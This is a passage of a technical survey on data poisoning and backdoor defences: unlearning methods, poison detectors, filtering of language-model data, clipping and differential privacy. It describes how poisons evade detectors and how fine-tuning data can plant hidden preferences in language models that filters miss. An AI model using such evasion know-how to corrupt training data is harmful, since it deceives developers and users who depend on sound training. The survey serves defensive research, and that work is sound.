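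Fine-tuning on clean images left the backdoors fully intact and changed the weights in a direction almost orthogonal to the one CUTS found. This is better evidence for the orthogonality hypothesis of Pawelczyk and colleagues than their own synthetic regression, because it comes from real networks. However, near-orthogonality could again mean that correction is slow rather than absent.

CUTS also complicates the claim that unrelated errors allow no generalisation. It raised the accuracy of a CLIP model trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels replaced at random from 76.2% to 95.5%, compared with 98.5% for a model trained on the correctly labelled part. The imitations were new images with random labels, so they contained no information about the individual errors. But two sets of random labels changed the weights in similar directions, which suggests that learning random labels does some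 general damage, such as blurring the boundaries between classes. CUTS can apparently undo much of that damage even when the examples that caused it have not been identified.

### Working without the known poisons

Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, start from a privacy problem. Most unlearning methods need the very data that somebody has asked the owner to delete. Their method, RELOAD, instead stores the total gradient of the training data at the end of training. When the owner deletes some examples, their gradient follows by subtraction:

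∇L(deleted data) = ∇L(all data) − ∇L(remaining data)

RELOAD takes one ascent step along this gradient, resets the weights that seem most responsible for the deleted data, and fine-tunes on the rest. It takes only one ascent step because the owner can subtract the deleted data's gradient only at the final parameters. The owner must also store a vector with one entry per model parameter.

SSD and Potion treat a weight as important to the poisons if it has a large effect on the model's loss or output on them. RELOAD instead resets weights for which the deleted data's gradient is small relative to the total gradient, on the reasoning that training has already fitted such weights closely to the deleted data.

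Newatia and colleagues report high accuracy on the affected data even when the owner knew only 10 of 100 poisons in CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, an older method did better but took much more computation. They also consider a variant in which the owner corrects the known poisons and returns them to the training set. The subtraction then gives the gradient of the old versions minus the gradient of the corrected ones.

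It is unclear why the other 90 poisons did not restore the backdoor, since RELOAD's last stage trains on them until convergence. In the linear model, 90 poisons of strength 3 would make the trigger work again after about 430 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, which is little more than one pass through the data in batches of 128. Until somebody explains the result or reproduces it with more poisons, it is weaker evidence than the result from Potion, whose method avoids training on the missed poisons.

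### What the poisons' strength changes

A stronger trigger should make a backdoor easier to locate from a few known poisons, but fewer missed poisons should then be enough to restore it. The linear model gives a rough idea of both effects. Suppose the owner estimates the trigger's direction by subtracting the average clean image from the average known poison. Variation between images makes this estimate less accurate, and averaging over k poisons divides the squared error by k. If the total variance of the images is 100, the estimate comes within 45 degrees of the true direction once k reaches 100 divided by the square of the trigger's strength.

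The table compares this with the number of missed poisons that would keep the trigger working after retraining, using the same 50,000 examples and clean variance as before. It assumes unlimited training and a trigger that is equally strong in training and at test time.

| Trigger strength | Known poisons needed to locate the direction | Missed poisons that restore the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,112 | 56 |
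| 1 | 100 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 | 1 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 |

Both numbers fall with the square of the strength until they reach one. Greater strength therefore helps methods that find and remove the direction, such as Potion and CUTS, but harms methods that train on the remaining data.

Stronger missed poisons also restore the trigger faster. At a learning rate of 0.1, a single missed poison of strength 3 would take about 54,000 steps, or nearly 140 passes through the data, while one of strength 30 would take about 390 steps, or one pass. The model probably exaggerates the danger from very strong poisons because it uses squared loss rather than logistic loss.

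The experiments support parts of this picture. Retraining clearly fails when enough poisons survive, but Goel and colleagues and the Potion experiments could not have tested fewer than ten survivors (10% of 100 poisons), and none of these studies left exactly one strong poison in the data. Potion's results with a single known poison show that one example can be enough to locate a simple trigger, but the triggers differed in shape and position as well as strength, so the results do not isolate the effect of strength. The sine wave, for example, was faint but also covered the whole image.

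Mozafari and colleagues varied the share of poisoned data from 2% to 20%. On the pretrained network, increasing the share made Potion much more destructive but had little effect on CUTS. This tests the combined force of the poisons rather than the strength of each one.

The experiments with partial knowledge also mostly assume that the known poisons are a random sample. A real detector might find the strong poisons first and leave weak ones that do little harm, or it might miss the most influential ones. Tracing an attack back to its sources could uncover more poisons, but whether the owner can then safely retrain depends on which ones are still missing.

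## Detecting influential poisons

Most removal methods require a list of at least some of the poisons, which the owner must first obtain. Detectors rely on measurable differences between poisons and clean examples, such as differences in their network features, their gradients, or how quickly the network learns them. These measures are distinct from the removal shift, so a poison can resemble clean examples on them and still change the model substantially.

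### Outlying features

Backdoor poisons share a trigger, and a network that has learned the trigger responds to it in its internal features. This should displace the poisons' features from those of clean images in a common direction. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a detector. The owner trains a network on the suspect data and then, for each class:

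1. collects the feature vector R(x) that a late layer computes for every image with that label, and subtracts the class average R̄;
2. finds the direction v along which these centred vectors vary most;
3. gives each image the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²;
4. removes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisons the owner expects.

Finally, the owner retrains from scratch on what is left.

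Suppose the poisons make up a share ε of a class, their average features lie at a distance Δ from those of the clean images, and neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. The poisons then add a variance of ε(1 − ε)Δ² along the line between the two averages. If this is large enough, v points roughly along that line. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate nearly all the poisons from nearly all the clean images if

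Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

This means a distance of about 11 standard deviations for poisons that make up 5% of a class, and 24 for those that make up 1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and its constant was not optimized.

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they added 250 or 500 mislabelled poisons to one class. Whenever the trigger worked at least 97% of the time, one round of removal left at most four poisons in the data. In the weakest attack, which worked 74% of the time, 57 of the 250 poisons survived, too few to restore the backdoor after retraining. The same calculation was not useful on raw pixels. Training evidently amplifies the trigger, and the better the network has learned it, the easier the poisons are to find.

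The method discards many clean images because the owner doesn't know which class contains the poisons. If the owner expects at most 500 poisons, the method removes 750 images from each of ten classes, so even if it caught all 500, only one in 15 removed images would be a poison. In a later comparison on CIFAR-10 by Li and colleagues, 1.3% to 3.6% of the images it flagged were poisons.

Researchers still use spectral signatures. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) describes essentially the same score, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) re-examines it for models of program code. Every attack tested on those models succeeded completely, even with 1% of the data poisoned. Clean-label poisoning is a known weakness of the method. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) reports a clean-label backdoor whose poisons had no outlying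 scores. One likely reason is that such poisons belong to the class they are labeled as, so their features start out among those of the clean images.

### Isolation in gradient space

Targeted poisons have no trigger, but they need unusual gradients to work. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) looked for the smallest group of gradient-matching poisons that would make an attack succeed. When a network was trained from scratch with 500 poisons, about 8% of them were enough, and the rest had no effect without them. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the limit on pixel changes, which lets the attacker bring only a few images' gradients close to the target gradient. Early in training, the gradients of these few poisons differ from those of other images in their class, and also from one another because each poison started from a different image.

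This is consistent with the earlier finding that alignment makes poisons powerful, because gradients can look unrelated in pairs and still add up. If 250 poison gradients of norm 1 each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the target gradient and are otherwise unrelated, two of them typically have a similarity of only 0.09 with each other. Their sum has a component of 75 along the target and only about 15 in all other directions combined.

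Their defence, EPIC, removes isolated points while training is under way. After a warm-up of 10 to 30 epochs, it repeats the following steps every few epochs:

1. For each example, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of the last layer, which is much cheaper than the full gradient.
2. In each class, choose a set of representatives (medoids) that minimises the total distance from every example's gradient to the nearest representative.
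3. Assign each example to its nearest representative.
4. Drop every representative that has no example assigned to it except itself.

On 100 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, gradient matching succeeded against 45% of undefended ResNet-18 networks. EPIC reduced the attack's success rate to 2.3% when it used 10% of the data as representatives, and accuracy fell from 95.0% to 92.5%. When it used 30%, the success rate fell to 0.7% and accuracy to 87.1%. With spectral signatures as the defense, the attack succeeded 10% of the time. Dropping the examples with the highest loss did badly because it removed more clean images and missed the effective poisons.

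Without a defense, attacks using the same poisoned datasets succeeded 25% of the time after 40 epochs and 45% after 200. This fits the idea that poisons gain influence as training continues, but the two schedules also changed the learning rate at different times, so training length may not be the only cause.

EPIC should fail when two poisons have nearly the same gradient, because one would usually be assigned to the other and both would be kept. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that clusters of effective poisons would get past the defence, though they expect such clusters to be hard to make. Against a backdoor made by gradient matching, whose poisons all serve the same purpose across many test images, EPIC reduced attack success from 79% to 12%, a weaker result than for single targets. Two years later, *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) still described EPIC as the state of the art for detecting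 clean-label poisons.

### How quickly the network learns an example

A network usually learns a backdoor before it has learned the ordinary task, because one simple pattern is enough to fit all the poisons. A low loss early in training is therefore a sign of poisoning. But some clean images are easy to learn too, so a fixed loss cutoff either misses poisons or discards too much clean data.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, deal with the overlap by training a model to be as strongly backdoored as possible and using it to sort the data. Their method, HARVEY, has four stages:

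1. Train a network for 20 epochs and label the half of the data with the lowest loss "suspect".
2. Train a fresh reference model on the suspects and use gradient ascent to make it worse at the rest. Sort all the data again with this model, keep the most suspicious half of the new suspects for the next round of training, and repeat for 20 rounds.
3. Recover clean images that the last reference model wrongly flagged. It tends to flag the attacker's chosen class as a whole, so this stage sorts the suspects again with the reference model from the first round, which still knows something about the ordinary task.
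4. Train the final network on everything that is no longer suspect.

The score in stage 2 is a "reverse" cross-entropy, C · (1 − p), where p is the probability the reference model gives the example's label and C is a constant. The cutoff is C/2, so the rule flags an example if the model gives its label a probability above one half.

HARVEY was tested on CIFAR-10 against six backdoor attacks, five of which poisoned 10% of the data. On a ResNet-18, attack success fell from almost 100% to between 0.5% and 1.2%, while average accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. When the trigger was a faint pattern blended over the whole image, HARVEY found all 5,000 poisons but also discarded about 2,200 clean images. The whole process took 57 minutes, compared with 31 for ordinary training.

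Zhao and Wressnegger also tried using many copies of one clean image as a decoy, to give the method something else that was easy to learn. The attacks still succeeded less than 3% of the time, but accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%.

HARVEY depends on the poisons being easier to learn than clean data, and 10% is a large share of poison. In the linear backdoor model, poisons of strength 3 add a curvature of 0.9 along the trigger when they make up 10% of the data, but only 0.045 at 0.5%, so a network would learn the rarer trigger about 20 times as slowly. Zhao and Wressnegger report that HARVEY also works at shares below 10%. They did not test targeted poisons without a trigger, which give the reference model no common shortcut to learn.

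### Tracing one failure back to its causes

A model's owner may first learn of an attack from a single wrong prediction, such as a car's network classifying a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Influence functions can estimate which training images contributed most to that prediction, but used directly they flag many clean images, because a network also relies on clean data for every prediction.

Δ-Influence, the method of Li and colleagues, measures how much each example's influence changes when the failed test case changes. Let z be the failed test image with the wrong label that the network gave it. A transformation gⱼ blurs, rotates or recolours the image and pairs it with a random label. For each training example i, the method computes

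Δᵢⱼ = influence of i on gⱼ(z) − influence of i on z

A poison that links this image to the attacker's label should lose influence when a transformation breaks that link, so its Δᵢⱼ should be strongly negative. The change for a clean example is usually small and has no consistent sign. The method flags an example if its Δᵢⱼ falls below a threshold for nearly all the transformations.

Comparing an example's influence before and after a transformation partly avoids the problem with high-leverage points. In linear regression, omitting the leverage correction shrinks both of a training point's scores by the same factor, so the change in influence keeps its sign. But the estimated change is still too small, so a poison with very high leverage could fail to reach the threshold.

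Li and colleagues tested their method on ResNet-18 networks against EK-FAC, the influence approximation it is built on. The table shows the share of the poisons in CIFAR-10 each method found and, in brackets, the share of flagged images that were poisons.

| Attack | Spectral signatures | EK-FAC | Δ-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 88% (1.3%) | 100% (2.9%) | 100% (13.3%) |
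| Gradient matching | 97% (1.4%) | 17% (0.8%) | 19% (3.3%) |
| Patch | 88% (3.6%) | 67% (2.8%) | 99% (17.6%) |

For the faint pattern, EK-FAC and Δ-Influence both found all 500 poisons, but EK-FAC flagged about 17,000 images in total, while Δ-Influence flagged about 3,800. Retraining without the flagged images brought attack success below 5% in all six combinations of the three attacks with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for Δ-Influence, and in three of the six for EK-FAC.

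On the faint-pattern attack in CIFAR-10, the method needed random labels to find most of the poisons and image changes to flag fewer clean images. With random labels alone, it still found every poison, but the share of flagged images that were poisons fell by more than half. With image changes alone, it found only 26% of the poisons.

The gradient matching attack failed after Li and colleagues removed the 19% of poisons they had found, but it succeeded every time when they removed the other 81% instead. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that few such poisons matter. However, the first removal also took out about 2,800 clean images that seemed to influence the failed prediction, while the second took out none. Removing those clean images might have changed the prediction by itself, and the experiment didn't control for that.

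The method detects poisons more precisely when it starts from more failed cases. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, the share of flagged images that were poisons rose from 49% with one failed case to 67% with five. The method is less reliable when the owner has found a poison in the training data but hasn't seen a failure. When Li and colleagues started from a gradient-matching poison in CIFAR-10 instead of the failed test image, the method found only 8% of the poisons and the attack still worked after retraining, although the same substitution worked on CIFAR-100. They attribute the CIFAR-10 result to the poisons jointly influencing the target much more than they influence each other. The method also can't help against a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

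### Curvature with respect to the input

A trigger is a small input change with a large effect on the output, so a backdoored network should be unusually sensitive in the trigger's direction. The input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, measures this sensitivity. For a CIFAR-10 image, it has 3,072 rows and columns. If the loss is far more sensitive in one input direction than in the others, the matrix has one large eigenvalue, a "spike", and the corresponding eigenvector should look like the trigger.

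Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, derives how large the spike should be. The derivation uses kernel ridge regression, a model whose output is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

Here k(x, xᵢ) is the similarity between two inputs, and training chooses the weights aᵢ to fit the labels with a squared loss and a penalty of strength λ. Suppose m of the n training examples are mislabelled poisons that lie almost on top of one another at a point ζ, all with the same label, +1 or −1. Let x₀ be a test input with the trigger. Granziol assumes that the poisons account for nearly all of the change in both the output and its gradient at x₀, so the clean data's contribution can be ignored. The m poisons then act like a single point with the weight

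S = m / (nλ + m · k(ζ, ζ))

They change the output at x₀ by an amount of size

Δf = k(x₀, ζ) · S

The gradient of the output with respect to the input has the length ‖∇k(x₀, ζ)‖ · S. For squared loss, the main part of the input Hessian is this gradient times its own transpose. Such a matrix curves in only one direction (it has rank one), and its single non-zero eigenvalue is the squared length of the gradient. Eliminating S gives the law

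Λ = R · (Δf)², where R = ‖∇k(x₀, ζ)‖² / k(x₀, ζ)²

The spike Λ therefore grows with the square of the poisons' effect. When there are few poisons, doubling their number doubles the effect and quadruples the spike. The spike is visible only if it exceeds Λ_clean, the largest curvature that clean data produce, which requires an effect above √(Λ_clean / R). If R is small, an attack can succeed with an effect well below this threshold.

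For a common similarity measure, k = exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where r is the distance between two inputs and ℓ is a length scale, R is r²/ℓ⁴. It shrinks to zero as the triggered test input approaches the poisons. Granziol calls this the near-clone regime. With ℓ = 1 and enough poisons to make S equal to 1, the formulas give:

| Distance from test input to poisons | Effect on output | Spike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
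| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |

The spike vanishes where the effect is strongest, because the output forms a rounded peak at the poisons and is flat at the top.

Granziol describes such poisons as provably undetectable by spectral methods, but the proof covers only one part of the input Hessian at one place. One length scale from the poisons, the same peak is steepest, and the spike there is 0.37. An owner who had inputs at that distance could see the spike, but such inputs are hard to find without knowing the trigger.

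The kernel model also leaves out feature learning. It describes extremely wide networks under particular conditions, in which the similarity measure stays fixed during training. In ordinary networks the measure changes, and Granziol argues that this change creates near-clones, because a well-trained network gathers all images with the same label around a common point in its last layer. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, the average position of triggered images from each of the other nine classes was 1.1 to 1.8 from the centre of the attacker's class, compared with 5.1 to 6.2 without the trigger. A typical clean member of that class was about 2.2 from the centre. However, the output can change more steeply with the pixels for one input than for another even when the two are close in the last layer, and Granziol did not measure how far the real network departs from the theory's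 assumptions.

This clustering also casts doubt on spectral signatures, which work only if the poisons are separable from clean images with the same label. Tran and colleagues used a slightly earlier layer, where the poisons were still separable, so whether the method works may depend on the choice of layer.

Granziol tested the predicted lag on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a 110-layer residual network and a small L-shaped trigger. As the poisoned share of the training data rose from 0.1% to 3%, the trigger began to work before the top eigenvector of the input Hessian resembled it. The resemblance appeared at higher shares, then sometimes faded although the attack still worked. In those cases the trigger had often moved to the second or third eigenvector, so a model's owner should examine several. Granziol measured the resemblance by comparing eigenvectors with the known trigger. An owner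 without it would have to recognise the trigger in a picture of the eigenvector, and the pattern could appear in the wrong place when training included random crops and flips.

A subtle warping of the image is harder for a person to notice than the L shape, but it produced a visible grid in the top eigenvector even with 0.1% of the data poisoned. In either case, the owner can see from the eigenvector what the trigger looks like, but has to search separately for the images that contain it.

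Curvature with respect to the parameters gives a different kind of clue. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of pure noise with random labels. They kept only the part of one layer's weights that lay in the directions to which the output was most sensitive. When they kept 45 directions in the first layer, the network had almost its full accuracy on real images but gave less than 30% of the noise images their assigned labels. This suggests that the network stored the memorised labels mostly in the flat directions, to which the output was less sensitive, and it fits the earlier account of where poisons act. Applying the same cut to the last layer did not separate memorisation of the noise from accuracy on real images.

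They repeated the test with 10% of the labels flipped. The separation was clear when they measured sensitivity on correctly labelled images, but much weaker in later layers when they included the flipped ones, so an owner would need clean data before running the test. The noise images and flipped labels were also unrelated errors that the network had to store separately, so the result may not hold for poisons that share a direction.

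### Does a stronger poison show more?

We can use the linear backdoor model to compare several detection signals on the same poisons. As in the earlier table on trigger strength, 1% of the examples are poisons and the clean data have a variance of 1 along the trigger. Each gradient below is the component along the trigger's weight.

| Training strength | Removal shift | Poison gradient before the trigger is learned | Poison gradient after training | Variance the poisons add | Input curvature |
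|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.055 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.09 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 20 | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.06 | 60 | 6 | 9 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 200 | 2 | 100 | 0.0004 |

A larger input change makes poisons easier to detect by their large gradients early in training and by the variance that spectral signatures measure. But the poisons in the table that are easiest to detect in these ways have the smallest removal shift. The poisons with the largest shift, at a strength of 10, add no more variance than the clean data already have. The gradient after training and the input curvature track the removal shift instead, since the input curvature here is the square of the learned weight.

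The gap widens if the clean data hardly vary along the trigger. With 250 poisons among 50,000 examples, and a clean variance of 0.0001 along the trigger and 1 in the most variable direction, the trigger flips an input's class once its strength reaches 0.14. If the poisons make up 5% of the examples with their label, they dominate the variance only once the strength reaches about 4.6. Between these strengths, the backdoor works but the data's most variable direction does not reveal it. Real networks narrow this gap by amplifying the trigger in their features. Mislabelled poisons also keep some features of their original class, which gives a detector more evidence.

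Experiments support the claim that a poison's strength and visibility are only loosely connected. When Yang and colleagues doubled the permitted change to each pixel value from 8 to 16 out of 255, the success rate of gradient matching after 40 epochs rose from 25% to 90%. In both cases, the mildest version of EPIC blocked about 89% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The stronger poisons were therefore about as easy to stop as the weaker ones, although the test with larger changes used only 20 datasets. In Tran and colleagues' experiments with patches, the more effective backdoors were generally easier to clean up.

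### Filtering language-model data

Developers of language models can inspect text for poisons before training on it, which works well when the poison is overt. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) checked a dataset whose poisons contained a made-up trigger word. Comparing word frequencies caught 100% of the poisons, as did having another language model review the text. In a subtler dataset, harmless-looking facts about food were meant to change a model's behaviour. Comparing word frequencies caught none of these poisons, but a language model told about the attack caught them all.

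The same filters failed on the paper's own attack. Its poisons are short, ordinary answers to everyday questions. They were written by a model instructed to favour some person, country or religion, and all recognisable traces of that preference were removed. Models fine-tuned on these answers still picked up the preference, even when the model that wrote the answers came from a different developer. No filter caught more than 6% of the poisons, not even a reviewer with a full description of the attack. The simpler versions of the filters also flagged 4% to 8% of clean text, so they did no better than chance.

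GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, named the attacker's choice for one target as its favourite in 64% of answers after a random tenth of the data was removed, and in 66% after the fully informed reviewer filtered the data. Having another model paraphrase every answer reduced the figure to 44%. Paraphrasing sometimes had a larger effect than the "marginal" one Draganov and colleagues describe. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and a different target, it reduced the figure from 78% to 24%.

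Spectral signatures and three related methods also failed, but the test put them at a disadvantage. Draganov and colleagues applied them to features from a general-purpose sentence model, although Tran and colleagues had found that the features need to come from a network that has learned the backdoor. More importantly, every example in the main datasets was poisoned. A method that looks for a deviating minority has no clean majority to compare it with in such data, and a filter that catches 6% of the examples leaves only poisoned ones.

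Each poisoned example carries only a weak signal, even for a classifier trained on real samples of the poison. The classifier labelled each answer as clean or as favouring one of four targets, and it was right about 30% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Filtering with it stopped one of the four attacks. That accuracy is very poor for sorting individual examples, but over 1,000 examples it would mean 300 correct labels instead of 200, and chance would typically shift that number by only about 13. The owner could be almost certain that the dataset was poisoned without knowing which examples to remove. However, training the classifier requires samples of the same poison, which a real owner is unlikely to have.

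These poisons are an extreme case of alignment, since each contributes very little but their combined effect is large. The attack depends on the poisons' share of the data, so an attacker who controls only a small part of a dataset would achieve much less.

Questioning the trained model can reveal poisoning that the filters miss. Draganov and colleagues asked models directly about their preferences and had another model judge the answers. The judge found something odd in every test of the simple attack, compared with 30% of tests of an unpoisoned model. The method did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger, because the questions did not contain the trigger.

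## Limiting each example's influence during training

Detection and removal usually begin after the poisons have changed the model. A developer can instead limit how much any one example changes the model during training, without first identifying suspicious examples. These limits also apply to clean examples, so they usually reduce accuracy.

### A cap on each gradient

The simplest limit is per-example clipping. Before averaging a batch, the training algorithm shortens every gradient longer than a chosen length C:

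clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

This limit removes most of a single strong poison's influence. In the earlier one-parameter regression, 100 clean points pulled the slope towards 1, and one poison with A = 100 moved it to −0.98. With C = 1, the poison's pull is at most 1, and the clean points balance it at a slope of 0.99. Removing the poison then shifts the slope by only 0.01, compared with 1.98 before.

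Clipping preserves each gradient's direction, so the gradients of poisons that point the same way still add up. Fifty copies of the same poison would pull with a combined force of 50 and shift the slope by 0.5.

Each time a poison appears in a batch of size B, it moves the parameters by at most ηC/B, where η is the learning rate. Over E passes through the data, the direct push of m poisons is therefore at most

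E · m · ηC / B

With a learning rate of 0.1, a clipping threshold of C = 1, batches of 100 and 100 passes over the data, one poison's gradients can move the weights by at most 0.1 in total, and the gradients of 250 poisons can move them by at most 25. In a linear model with a smooth convex loss and a small learning rate, the same limit applies to the whole difference between the weights trained with and without the poisons, because steps on clean data cannot move two such models further apart. In a deep network, steps on clean data can increase that difference, so the limit covers only the poisons' own gradients.

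A limit of 25 gives little protection. In the linear backdoor model, with 250 poisons of strength 3 among 50,000 examples, a weight of 0.33 along the trigger is enough to flip an input's class. Before the weight reaches that value, each poison's gradient along the trigger is between 3 and 6. Clipping it to 1 delays the flip from about 150 steps to about 670, still less than two passes through the data in batches of 128. A lower cap would delay it further, but a cap below the typical clean gradient also slows learning of the real task.

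### Measured gradients of poisons

Clipping became a serious candidate for a general defence after Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) compared the gradients of poisons and clean data in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*. They trained small models on Fashion-MNIST and averaged each group's gradients in every epoch. For pictures of dresses blended with coats and labelled "dress", the average poison gradient was longer than the clean one and pointed partly against it. For a backdoor patch, the poison gradient was much longer at first, but the ratio of its length to that of the clean gradient fell towards zero as the network learned the patch. The ratio was higher when they retrained a finished model, because its clean gradients had already shrunk.

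However, the average gradient depends on how closely the gradients' directions agree as well as on their size. If 10,000 clean gradients of norm 1 point in unrelated directions, their average has a norm of about 0.01, while the average of 100 identical poison gradients of norm 1 has a norm of 1. The ratio is about 100 even though every gradient has the same norm, so clipping each gradient would not change it.

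As a defence, Hong and colleagues used DP-SGD, a training algorithm designed for privacy. It clips each example's gradient to at most length C, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to the sum of the clipped gradients in each batch. They often set the noise too low to provide meaningful privacy.

Limiting each example's influence worked best against attacks with a single clean-label poison. On a dataset of shopping records, clipping alone cut the attack's success rate from 47% to 9%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clipping alone cut the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost 48% of its accuracy. Adding noise gave the same protection with a 15% loss. Using DP-SGD only for the initial training also helped. Ordinary retraining on poisoned shopping records then let 17% of attacks succeed instead of 47%.

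Clipping rarely stopped attackers who could use several poisons. On the shopping records, lowering the cap from 8 to 0.1 raised the average number of poisons needed from 1.08 to 5.43, but about 95% of the attacks still succeeded. Adding enough noise to reduce the success rate to 7% also cut the model's accuracy by three quarters.

A rough calculation shows why noise fails here. In a batch of B examples out of n, m aligned poisons contribute a push of about mCB/n. Like the random variation between batches, the noise builds up more slowly than this push, which overtakes it after about

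T = (σn / (Bm))² steps

With σ = 1, 50,000 examples and batches of 100, this takes one poison 250,000 steps, or 500 passes through the data. It takes 250 aligned poisons four steps.

Hong and colleagues also tested indiscriminate attacks on a linear classifier, adding 40 poisons for every 100 clean images. Random label flips reduced accuracy by 2.8% without clipping and by 1.1% with it. Clipping did not help against a stronger attack, and a cap of 2 increased the drop in accuracy from 17.8% to 21.7%. That attack's 4,320 poisons were copies of only three images. Hong and colleagues call such poisons unrealistic, but the copies are an extreme case of alignment, which clipping does not change.

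### What differential privacy guarantees

A training algorithm is differentially private if the (ε, δ) inequality from certified unlearning holds for any change to one example. A model trained this way therefore satisfies certified unlearning for a single deletion without any update.

For m poisons, one applies the inequality m times. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, describe the attacker's goal by a cost J that is zero if the attack succeeds perfectly. If δ is zero, they prove that

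J(with m poisons) ≥ e^(−mε) · J(without poisons)

An attacker must therefore alter at least ln(τ)/ε examples to reduce the cost by a factor of τ. The guarantee weakens exponentially as m grows. For a trigger that works in 1% of models trained on clean data, the table gives the highest share of models in which it could work after poisoning.

| Poisons | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
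| 1 | 1.01% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 2.7% | no guarantee |
| 50 | 1.6% | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 250 | 12% | no guarantee | no guarantee |

DP-SGD has a positive δ, which weakens the bound further. An attacker with enough poisons might reduce the cost to zero, which is impossible when δ is zero.

In practice, private training often resists more poisons than the theorem covers. Ma and colleagues' attacks did less damage than their bound allows. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (Razmi, Lou and Xiong, 2023) tested a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, using a pretrained network whose final layers were trained with DP-SGD. At ε = 1, the attack failed completely when the attacker poisoned up to 10% of one class, and accuracy fell by about 10%. The attack grew more successful as the number of poisons rose.

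Ten per cent of a CIFAR-10 class is 500 images, for which the theorem allows a factor of e^500, far too large to explain the protection. Razmi and colleagues mention Jagielski and Oprea's 2021 objection that DP-SGD may resist poisons because of settings other than its noise. The evidence seems to favour this view. The attack's success depended strongly on the optimiser, the learning rate and the clipping length, and Hong and colleagues had already found benefits even when training provided almost no privacy.

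At the weakest privacy setting that kept this attack's success at or below 1%, DP-SGD reached 88.7% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for the undefended network. ALIBI, which adds noise only to the labels, reached 89.5% in less than half the training time. Both methods benefited from the pretrained features, which needed no noise.

Certificates can be stronger if they are derived by tracking the noise through training instead of summarising it in one pair of numbers. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) does this for DP-SGD. It also points out that an earlier analysis by Liu and colleagues did not account for the larger effect that more poisons can have on each training step, so the earlier certificates were presumably too optimistic.

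At the noise levels in the 2026 experiments, one can treat each step as adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σn/B, in units of one clipped gradient. With σ = 3, batches of 128 from 50,000 images and eight epochs, m aligned poisons shift the outcome by at most 0.048m standard deviations. If 99% of models trained this way give an image the same label, that label provably remains the most common with up to 48 poisons. With 100 epochs, the limit falls to 13 poisons. This guarantee applies to the majority vote of many separately trained models, so the owner has to train them all.

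### Robust averages and the number of parameters

Another approach is to replace the ordinary average of the gradients with one that outliers cannot drag far. The clipped mean averages the gradients after clipping each to a fixed length. The geometric median is the vector g that minimises the total distance to all the gradients:

Σ ‖g − gᵢ‖

Every gradient pulls on the geometric median with the same force, regardless of its distance from the median. As long as fewer than half of the gradients come from poisons, the poisons can't move the median arbitrarily far.

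However, Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, proves that poisons can still control the final model. The setting is linear or logistic regression with D parameters, H honest points and P poisons, which the attacker can place anywhere. The honest inputs are spread evenly over all directions. In these models, a point's gradient always lies along the line of its input, so in high dimensions it is almost perpendicular to the direction the model needs to move in. After clipping to length 1, a typical honest gradient contributes only about 1/√D in the useful direction. The honest points together contribute about H/√D, while aligned poisons can contribute P. The poisons can therefore win if

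D > H²/P², up to a constant

With 50,000 honest points and 250 poisons, this is about 40,000 parameters.

The theorem itself requires D to be at least 169H²/P², which is 6.76 million here. It also requires at least 1,024 parameters and at least 6,272 · D · ln D honest points, which means at least 44 million honest points. Under these conditions, the attacker can turn any chosen model into a stationary point, where training would stay if it got there, with a probability of at least 1 − 2/D. A variant for smaller datasets would need over 400,000 poisons in this example. Neither version covers a dataset of 50,000, so the figure of 40,000 is only a scaling estimate.

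It may still be roughly right for this kind of model. In noiseless linear regression with H honest points and D parameters, the honest gradients, each scaled to length 1, add up to a vector of length about √(H + 0.64H²/D). For 50,000 honest points, this length falls below 250 at about 130,000 parameters. With the geometric median, the poisons' gradients can be exactly zero at the attacker's chosen model, so a search for large gradients there would not find them.

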